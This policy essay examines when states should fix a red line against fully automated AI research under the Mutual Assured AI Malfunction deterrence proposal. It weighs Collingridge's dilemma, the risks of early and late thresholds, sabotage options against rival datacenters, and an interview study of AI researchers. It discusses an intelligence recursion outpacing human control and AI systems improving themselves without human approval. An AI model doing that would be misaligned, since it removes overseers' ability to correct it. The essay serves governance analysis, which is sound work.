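# When to fix a red line for automated AI research: the risks of setting it too early or too late, and the case for revisable thresholds

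## Deterring automated AI research, and why the timing of the threshold is a problem

A red line for automated AI research is a limit that one state sets on another's use of AI systems to build better AI systems, with a warning that it will respond if the other crosses it. In the best-known version of the idea, from March 2025, three American authors argued that the great powers could deter one another from the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Much of the thinking comes from nuclear strategy, but nuclear strategists knew what a detonation looked like. Nobody has yet seen AI systems do all of AI research without human researchers, so nobody can say from experience when it becomes dangerous, how fast it would go, or what a foreign intelligence service would see of it.

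A government that fixes a red line now may put it in the wrong place, but one that waits for better evidence may not get it until automated AI research is moving too fast for the government to respond. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this dilemma in 1980, using the car as an example, but his account only partly applies to deterrence.

### How a deterrent threat works

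Deterrence means discouraging another party from an act by making it expect that the act will fail or leave it worse off. It involves an act the deterring state wants to prevent, a red line, and a threat. The red line is a limit, and the state says or hints that it will respond if a rival crosses it. The threat is the response the rival has to expect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates these three elements with Taiwan. The United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. Its red line is the start of such an attack, though a policy of "strategic ambiguity" leaves this implicit. Its threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage.

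A red line also needs a threshold, the measurable condition that decides whether the rival has crossed it. Setting the threshold is most of the problem in deterring automated AI research, whereas for Taiwan it hardly needs discussion because an invasion fleet is difficult to mistake for anything else.

A threat works only if the rival believes it. MIRI divides this credibility into capability and will. The deterring state must have the technical means to carry out its response, and the resolve to do so even though the response will hurt it too. A state that has excellent means but obviously dreads the consequences will not deter anyone for long. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh harms against gains, though it need not do so perfectly. The deterring state must be able to monitor the red line and explain it clearly, and the rival must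 be unable to carry out the unwanted act without crossing it.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that an act will fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment persuades the rival that it will end up worse off even if the act succeeds, as with threatened sanctions. Denial tends to be more stable and less likely to lead to escalation, but it loses its force if the deterring state cannot come close to guaranteeing failure. A threat to sabotage an AI project is mainly a threat of denial, meant to make the rival give up the project because it expects never to finish it.

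### The proposal: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had already called in *TIME* for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter. Unlike that moratorium, MAIM could begin without a treaty.

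Its argument is that a state racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals' survival, so they will act before the project is complete. The state may lose control of what it builds, which would endanger every state. Or it may keep control and gain the means to dominate its rivals, perhaps by finding a way around their nuclear deterrents. Little is known about which of these would happen, but the argument does not depend on knowing.

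Rivals could respond with increasingly severe measures. The mildest is espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages. Covert sabotage comes next, which includes stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), quietly degrading its training, and making its chips fail more often. More severe still are open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that feed them, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because frontier AI projects are so exposed to the milder measures. They also say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has announced it.

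They also deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare themselves with the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wishing for a nuclear exchange. This denial is in slight tension with their advice that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for this purpose, although anyone who wants a threat to deter also has to want the means to carry it out. They intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope it allows time for inspections and agreements, after which the powers might supervise a slow version of automated research together and share the benefits.

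MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that directly affects timing, as its defenders acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on pre-emption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but it has to pre-empt before the harm occurs, based on a judgement that the harm is coming. So MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, needs a threshold that triggers action in place of the harm itself, which will never occur if the policy works.

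### What counts as fully automated AI research

The proposal singles out what it calls an "intelligence recursion", defined as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out the whole research cycle without human researchers: they propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, read the results and train the successor model. If people still do some necessary part of that work, it is AI-assisted research, however much the AI contributes. The proposal also distinguishes the term from the older "recursive self-improvement", which suggests a single program rewriting itself. An intelligence recursion instead involves a large population of AI systems that jointly design the next generation.

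*Superintelligence Strategy* does not turn this definition into a formal red line. It lists fully autonomous AI research as one of three capabilities that should drive policy, along with highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, and recommends watching these instead of the vaguer milestone of "artificial general intelligence". Hendrycks was more explicit soon afterwards in a post that MIRI quotes, where he gave a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that disruption would clearly be warranted in such a case.

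Current practice falls short of the definition, but the gap is shrinking and hard to measure. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) cites one frontier developer's reports that AI was writing more than four fifths of its new code by May 2026 and that its model led 26 percent of in-house research and development tasks by August. Another developer expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The companies reported these figures themselves, and "led" is a matter of judgement. Even so, the figures suggest that the shift from assisted to automated research will be gradual, so a threshold has to be set at some point along it.

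The reason to single out automated AI research is that its product is itself a kind of researcher, which creates a feedback loop. This is not true in most fields. A better battery, for example, does not make anyone better at designing batteries. Suppose a group of AI systems finds a way to train a model that is slightly better at research than they are. The developer loads the new model onto the chips that ran the old one, and the next round starts with a stronger team. That team should find the next improvement sooner, and the one after that sooner still. A human research community cannot grow like this, because raising and training a scientist takes decades, while copying a model takes very little time.

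Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. On the crude assumption that speed and headcount simply multiply, the copies would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that progress would speed up a millionfold, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup would squeeze a decade of AI development into a year. A similar picture appears in an autumn 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian press account of the paper, they expect that a single developer could command the equivalent of "millions" of leading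 human researchers once AI reaches expert level in the field.

The loop could also slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability, progress will slow however many copies are at work. Experiments need chips, and even a clever researcher has to wait for a training run to finish. According to the 2025 proposal, an "intelligence explosion" follows only if the rounds come fast enough and do not quickly level off. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors also call the consequences uncertain. Nobody has yet observed whether the loop would speed up or slow down, and a government cannot test it without doing what it wants to prevent.

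### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge set out the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology can be controlled in its early stages, but then "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

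The reasoning behind this starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harm, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Someone has to know that the technology does or will do harm, and someone has to be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol or the car's effects on social life. By the time everyone could see these effects, change had become hard. Collingridge called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

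Collingridge thought that people who make early decisions about a new technology decide under ignorance, which is worse than deciding under risk. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk because she knows the possible outcomes and the odds of each. Under ignorance, decision-makers do not even have the full list of outcomes, so calculating an expected gain makes no sense. Control is lost later because technologies become entangled, and changing one means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that by then groups with a stake in the technology have formed and will fight to keep it. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

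The *UCLA Law Review* article points out that the dilemma, in its starkest form, implies that technological risk cannot be controlled, which forty years of environmental and safety regulation refute. Some risks were manageable because their causes were familiar even when the technology was new, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. Others, such as those of nuclear power and civil aviation, were manageable because they came from a limited number of facilities, run by competent organizations with several layers of safeguards and a record of small failures to learn from. Croy similarly objects that societies are rarely either wholly ignorant or wholly too late. Most technologies fall in between, and people can make predictions of middling quality about them.

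These corrections are fair, but they apply only partly to automated AI research. It resembles nuclear power in that the largest projects depend on a few very large datacenters, but it differs in how experience accumulates. Regulators of reactors and aircraft learned from minor failures over decades, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues warn that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of an intelligence recursion, and that there may be only one chance to get it right. The *UCLA Law Review* article likewise counts letting control lag behind and then catch up as a success only where nature is forgiving and does not suddenly collapse. Measured trends and the companies' own reports do provide the intermediate knowledge that Croy describes for AI. A government can learn something from them about how near the process may be, but rather little about what will happen once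 it starts.

### What changes when the other party is a rival state

Collingridge wrote about societies that control their own technology. His dilemma has the same structure when one state tries to deter another, but the specifics differ.

A domestic regulator can license, inspect and fine firms. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, present the European Union's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma on these grounds. One of their examples is the regulatory sandbox, in which developers test systems under official supervision and the authorities can suspend the experiment if serious risks appear. A state has no such authority over a rival's laboratories, so it can only try to influence what the rival's leaders expect to happen to them.

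Like Collingridge's regulator, a state trying to deter a rival does not know what the technology will do. It also does not know how far the rival has got, since the rival has good reason to conceal its progress. Waiting helps with the first problem, because a state learns about automated research from its own laboratories and from published work, but it helps much less with the second. A government that delays its decision until it knows more may therefore understand the technology quite well and still know little about the rival's project.

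In the case that MIRI takes as typical, the United States and China deter each other, and MAIM includes limits on AI development at home. A state that proposes an early line therefore invites its rival to hold it to the same line, whereas a regulator who writes a strict rule gives up no research of its own. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, observes that Washington and Beijing both recognize the risks of advanced AI, but that neither is prepared to slow down because each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. This pushes both governments toward a late line, regardless of how good the evidence is.

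Control also disappears in another way. With the car, this took decades, as roads, fuel supply and habits grew together. With automated research, the process itself may end the chance to intervene. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warn, according to MK.ru, that the opportunity to act may close once an intelligence explosion begins. If the feedback loop works as its proponents fear, the time a state has left could become shorter than its response time, meaning the time it needs to detect a crossing, confirm it, decide and act. Late control in Collingridge's sense is expensive, but here it might be impossible, for instance if the rival's new AI has already given it defenses that the threatened sabotage cannot get through.

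The other way to lose control is for the rival to harden its project, for example by burying datacenters or shutting out spies and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is practical. They estimate that an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could still sabotage it during construction or through insiders. They still want the powers to agree not to try, and they cite as precedent the 1972 treaty that limited defenses against ballistic missiles, on the reasoning that a shield on one side would have tempted the other to strike first. Hardening is slow and partly visible from outside, so rivals would have some warning of it, but the research may move too fast for them to have any.

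Social entrenchment still matters. Datacenters that could run automated research may look from the outside like those that serve ordinary customers, and the more an economy depends on them, the more a strike harms people uninvolved in the research. But this harm grows over years, and the proposal is meant to limit it by separating acceptable uses from destabilizing ones.

Mistakes in timing are also more serious in deterrence than in domestic regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives a domestic example of acting too early and one of acting too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Countries survived these errors, serious as they were. In deterrence, acting too early could mean an attack on a nuclear-armed state over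 a project that would never have endangered anyone, while acting too late could mean that a rival acquires overwhelming power or that nobody controls the result.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is real but reply that any race toward superintelligence carries it, with or without MAIM. That seems a reasonable defense of their proposal, but it is less useful to an official who has to choose a date, because declaring a threshold turns a general risk of miscalculation into a commitment to act on a particular measurement that may be wrong.

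Finally, a threshold has to make clear to rivals what would provoke a response. A firm that does not understand a regulation can ask the regulator or go to court, but rival powers have no one to settle what a threshold means. Even a scientifically apt threshold will not deter if the other side cannot understand it. The threshold need not be precise, however. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, that nobody has specified how destructive, and that no rival has seemed eager to test the limit. They think ambiguity can help, provided that the powers keep discussing what they would and would not tolerate, and that a mild early act of sabotage can itself show a rival that it has crossed a line. They concede that a term as empty as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations.

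Covert sabotage, on the lower rungs of the ladder, fits poorly with this. Training runs are unpredictable enough that sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage. But a rival that blames a software bug for its setback has lost some time and received no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a general risk of sabotage deters even if no one can trace a particular act. That may hold for the decision to start a project, but the rival still would not know which activity provoked the sabotage, as a red line requires.

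### Whether any state has drawn the line

No government appears to have declared a red line on fully automated AI research by December 2026. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from well-placed people who were still calling for such limits. In October 2026, Chesterman called the absence of red lines, above all on uncontrollable and uncontainable AI, the global deficit in AI governance, and described international responses as overwhelmingly non-binding. A month earlier, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups jointly issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement.

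Heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, at about that time. In response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His demand concerns what companies do, which is a different matter from threatening a rival power.

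Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports a November warning from Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the result. Members of the US Congress responded with renewed calls for a pause. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), a South African opinion piece from the same month, still described the industry as relying largely on voluntary self-restraint.

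A state can convey a red line without declaring one, as the United States does over Taiwan, and a private warning between governments would leave no public trace. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the threat already exists, because any capable state can work out what its rivals would do. If so, the threat has no threshold, and each power has to guess how much automation the other would tolerate. Neither has had to say when it would decide on a limit.

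## What goes wrong with an early line and with a late one

A government that did settle on a limit could still get the timing wrong. It acts too early if it sets or enforces a threshold that turns out to mark no danger or to measure the wrong thing, and too late if doing so can no longer prevent the harm. Because setting and enforcing a threshold are separate acts, a government can make both errors with the same one. It might announce a threshold years too soon, watch a rival cross it harmlessly, and then hesitate to enforce it when a later crossing is dangerous.

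A research scientist who had left a frontier AI company described the same dilemma in a 2025 interview. He thought lines set too early could handicap beneficial development, but "setting them too late means they're useless when ...". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) identify him only as Participant 10, one of 25 researchers they interviewed that August and September for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

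### What 25 AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and the automation of AI research, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other technology firms and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and ended with a discussion of the risks of automated research and how to respond to them, including whether there were any red lines.

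Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed placed automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But the researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even those in favor thought it would be hard to specify a line, time it, and check compliance. Almost all favored transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Five clearly preferred such measures to rigid thresholds, often without being asked.

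In the interviews, at least some well-informed people who feared automated research did not want a red line on it.

We can conclude little more than that from the numbers. Field and colleagues say that the sample was not random, and they claim no consensus among AI researchers. Only about one in seven of the people they approached agreed to talk, and people who have written about intelligence explosions, or whom a colleague recommends as having thought hard about them, are probably more inclined than most to take them seriously. So "20 of 25" does not mean that four fifths of AI researchers agree. Field alone worked out the themes from the transcripts, and no second reader checked them. For the categorical results, including each person's position on red lines, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts one at a time and assign a category, with the option of marking a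 position as unclear. People often hedged in these conversations, so the reported split on red lines depends partly on how Claude interpreted them.

The interviews are better evidence about reasons. Someone who builds these systems can explain how a benchmark stops reflecting the ability it is meant to measure, and that explanation deserves weight however many colleagues share it. They have no special knowledge of how Beijing or Washington would react to a threat, and the questions did not cover that. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments", which could mean either a company's own pause or an attack on a rival's datacenter. They also defined automated research broadly, to include any system that can contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models. Some of the skepticism may therefore concern a much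 lower line than the one MAIM needs. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked, or had worked, for companies that a limit would bind.

### The ways an early line fails

A government that sets a red line before the feedback loop it fears has started cannot measure the loop itself, so it has to use an imperfect proxy. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

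The interviewees' suggested milestones show how this happens. One proposed watching for a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another was waiting for systems that can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and a third for a tenfold increase in the output of AI researchers. An AI could pass at least the coding test without any loop starting. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, AI systems could write all of a laboratory's code while the laboratory still relied on a few people to judge what to try next.

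An abstract line avoids this, but it can be hard to tell whether a system has crossed it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to the actual worry, but one interviewee pointed out that almost any AI work involves some intelligence and, say, an improvement to a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. If an AI system speeds up the compiler that its developer will use to train the next model, it is unclear whether the system has improved itself, and a rival's lawyers could easily argue that it had not.

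A threshold can also miss systems it should catch. MIRI notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be even at one narrow task, such as finding flaws in software. Models also improve after their main training, through further tuning and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and keep working on a long task. A government that tested a model the day its training finished could approve a system that crosses the threshold months later without a new training run.

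A state with leading laboratories should be able to notice either mistake at home. If the measure climbs past the threshold and the human researchers are as busy as ever, the threshold was too low or measured the wrong thing. If research speeds up sharply while the measure hardly moves, the mistake is more dangerous. A state without such laboratories would have to infer this from what others publish.

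**A rival crosses the line and nothing happens.** Participant 4, a research scientist at a frontier company, thought this likely for any capability threshold set in the near term. AI might reach the threshold, they said, and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", so a fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

A domestic regulator can tolerate a bad rule until it repeals it. A state trying to deter a rival is in a worse position, because its threat has to stay credible. Once the rival crosses the line, the state can either attack a project it now believes is harmless or do nothing. If it does nothing, the rival has seen it fail to enforce an announced limit and has some reason to expect the same at the next one. The state may truthfully explain that it chose a bad measure, but the rival may take this as an excuse for backing down.

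Officials could avoid the embarrassment of a line that looks silly in hindsight by never announcing a number, since an ambiguous limit can still deter. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, gives the example of Russia, which is more cautious about NATO airspace than it would be if incursions always went unpunished, though nobody has specified what a jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. But a rival cannot check its own conduct against an unstated limit. Participant 8, who had left a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what the rule is and whether anyone applies it.

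**It provokes an attack based on poor intelligence.** The RAND warning about premature attacks comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a reply published within a month of the MAIM proposal. The reply assessed whether a balance built on threats of preventive sabotage would keep the peace. Mazarr later restated its case and quoted from it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

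They doubted that a government would have reliable enough intelligence about a rival's AI progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Since neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, each would scrutinize the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and misperceptions would multiply. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards because MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first.

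The three also doubted that the threat was credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This doubt is consistent with their fear of a hair trigger, because a threat can be too weak to stop a rival's project and still strong enough to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely mostly on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, so the objection about targets is strongest against missile strikes, while the objection about intelligence applies to every kind of response.

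Where there is no obvious threshold, fixing one early would help a rival know what to avoid. It would do less to improve intelligence about the rival's research, and it could make bad intelligence more dangerous. In the late 1950s, American estimates credited the Soviet Union with many more long-range missiles than it had. The mistake led to a good deal of spending, but no American policy said that the United States would attack once the Soviet total passed some figure. A declared threshold for AI research would create such a policy, so a similar mistake could lead to an attack.

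Some planning for attacks has begun before anyone has set a standard of evidence for launching them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect competition between the United States and China. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, the options Stokes describes range from espionage to missile strikes, and he argues that Washington should begin working out what intelligence would justify the more aggressive ones. That is sensible advice, and it implies that nobody has yet worked this out in a form he could rely on. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

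This kind of early error may never be discovered. If a state sabotages a project that would have endangered no one, nobody finds out what the project would have become, and the officials responsible could believe for decades that they had prevented a catastrophe.

**An early line blocks useful work.** Participant 4 feared that by banning future progress "we may be actively harming ourselves". According to MIRI, a narrow ban is difficult because the abilities of frontier models tend to advance together. A company that sets out to build the best programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't intend to. A limit on the ability to do AI research would therefore also restrict a product that millions of programmers might use. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to restrain dangerous projects while keeping the benefits of the rest, but MIRI doubts that a line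 can separate them so neatly.

This harm is also hard to see, because a regulator can count accidents but not the discoveries that a limit prevented. The nearest thing to a warning might be companies steadily requesting exemptions for work that everyone agrees is harmless. Even that would be ambiguous, since companies also request exemptions for work that isn't harmless.

### The ways a late line fails

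**A late line leaves no time to act.** Hendrycks's example of a red line is the deployment of a fleet of automated researchers. MIRI objects that responding at that point is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The systems that would start the loop would already be running, and preventing it would depend on noticing them and stopping them at the first attempt.

The objection rests on what MIRI calls the "breakout" distance. In nuclear proliferation, the term refers to how far a state is from a bomb if it decides to build one. For AI, MIRI measures the distance from a use that everyone accepts, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage over a rival, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. This distance may be very short. A company with thousands of AI programmers working for its customers could reassign them to AI research without a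 new building, or perhaps even a new model. A rival would have to notice the change from abroad and respond with a speed and accuracy that MIRI thinks practically unattainable.

Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to take months and to be visible from outside, while others think it could be over too quickly for anyone to respond. MIRI's argument holds in either case, though it is stronger if the recursion is fast. Even with several months to respond, a state whose only red line is at the last step has no earlier step at which to correct a missed signal.

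Waiting also makes it harder to get the information that a late line would need. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing it cannot detect, and under this plan it can detect crossings only after the threat has worked. The state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary datacenters or assets unrelated to AI, but MIRI considers that unprecedented, and a government would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. A state that wants inspectors in place before a crossing therefore has to start bargaining for them well in advance.

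If a late line fails in this way, the failure will show only once, when the sabotage fails. By then, as Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued, the rival can prevent a strike altogether.

**No single step stands out.** Strategists worry about "salami slicing" over Taiwan and Ukraine, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response, until it has everything it wanted. MIRI applies the idea to automated research, where the speedup for human researchers grows smoothly with each new model.

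Suppose a laboratory hands over one in fifty of its research tasks to AI systems each month, which would complete the process in a little over four years. Each month, the deterring state has to decide whether that month's change is worth risking a war. The change is always small and the risk is about the same each time, so the state always decides against acting. If the red line is fully automated research, the laboratory would cross it when the last person whose work was still necessary stopped being necessary, which might look from outside like a minor staffing change. A developer could avoid crossing the line by keeping a few people to approve each experiment, and a foreign intelligence service would have trouble finding out whether they ever rejected one.

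Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected something like this gradual progress. Seventeen described a path from tools that speed up programmers, through systems that complete parts of a project under human direction, to systems that run whole research cycles. Participant 6, at a frontier company, objected to the idea of automated research as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working. Delaney describes a version that does not depend on what the AI systems are doing, in which a country slowly increases its computing capacity and the size of its training runs and never gives its rival a sharp jump to react to.

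Mazarr draws a more comforting conclusion from the same premise. If superintelligence emerges through many small steps, with some fields well behind others, no single moment will give one country absolute dominance. Scientific discoveries will still need checking and products will still need manufacturing, so a lead in AI would take years to become a practical advantage. On this view, it matters less that nobody can find the right place for a line, because no single step would be decisive.

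Progress that comes in small steps can still be fast, though he may be right about how the process has gone so far. The feedback loop is a reason to expect the steps to come closer together as AI takes over more of the work. Even if progress stays smooth throughout, a government could have only a few weeks to respond in the later stages. A deterring state may therefore still need a clear signal, even though the gradual start implies that it won't get one.

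The deterring state can also act in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja think a mild act of sabotage can show a rival where the limit is. Delaney adds that the two sides would then have time to negotiate before the conflict grew. This is the best answer to salami slicing, since a small response to a small step does not require anyone to risk a war.

Two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, provide a little evidence on how rivals might respond to low-level sabotage. MIRI's analyst commonly saw the American and Chinese players covertly and steadily sabotage each other's AI projects, while both kept developing AI more slowly than they would have otherwise. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development. He concedes that the sample is small, and players in a game have less to lose than governments do. But the result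 casts some doubt on the hope that low-level sabotage will teach a rival where the line is, because the players seem to have learned to put up with it.

**The strongest models never come out.** A government that waits for public evidence assumes that companies will release what they build. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release such models. (Their abstract gives a different figure, 17 of all 25, for those who expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such systems for themselves, so the exact share should not carry much weight.)

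Participants gave mostly economic reasons for a company to keep its best research model private. Selling access helps competitors catch up, and chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. Participant 10 estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more from using it than from renting it out. Participant 18 expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to produce smaller, cheaper models for sale. If so, tests by outsiders would understate the capabilities of the company's best model.

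Participants also gave reasons to expect releases. Companies need revenue, and Participant 23, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy when laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. Others mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. These pressures seem real, but they act more reliably on companies that have to impress investors than on state projects.

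AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that its proponents underrate how hard this is. Delaney is more optimistic about observation. He expects China to watch American AI closely, and he doubts that American companies are secure enough to stop it. But he thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might have accurate information about an American project and still misjudge what it meant. One of the academics interviewed, a professor from China, reported similar skepticism on Chinese social media. A late line can therefore fail even when a government is well informed, if the people reading the reports do not believe that what they describe is possible.

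The most useful sign of this failure would be a growing gap between the systems companies use internally and those they sell. Participant 24 suggested that if the most advanced systems were running only inside companies, that alone would be a warning that progress was about to become very fast.

A late line can give a rival time to protect its project. Delaney takes this possibility more seriously than Hendrycks and colleagues do. He thinks the United States might keep racing despite Chinese sabotage if it could move its work into hardened underground sites or spread its training runs over many locations. He also notes that computing power is currently very centralized and fairly easy to disrupt. If both points are right, the threat of sabotage is most credible now and weakens with each year that a rival spends moving underground or spreading out its training runs.

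Mazarr would replace MAIM with "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden its own so that no one could gain by attacking first. This might well be more stable, but once those defenses were in place, it would be too late to enforce a red line on automated research by sabotage. MAIM requires projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney lists what that would involve, including building datacenters in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the strictest level of cybersecurity. Few governments seem likely to deliberately leave their most valuable industry open to foreign hackers.

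Even a project without special protection can recover from sabotage. MIRI observes that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, is the usual example of successful sabotage, and it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Sabotage of this sort delays a project without ending it. The delay is useful when the project is years from completion, because the two governments can use the time to talk, but much less useful when the rival is a few months from what it believes will be permanent security.

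A red line set late looks aimed at one side, because a new limit introduced when one power is about to cross it is in practice a demand that the leader stop. A common limit set while neither power is close to automating its research places the same demand on both, and neither can be certain which of them it will stop first.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the threat of sabotage is meant to preserve a balance. That defense is much more persuasive if the state making the threat also restrains its own AI development. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China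 also restrained itself. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks that fear of American domination would incline China's leaders to race and to threaten at the same time.

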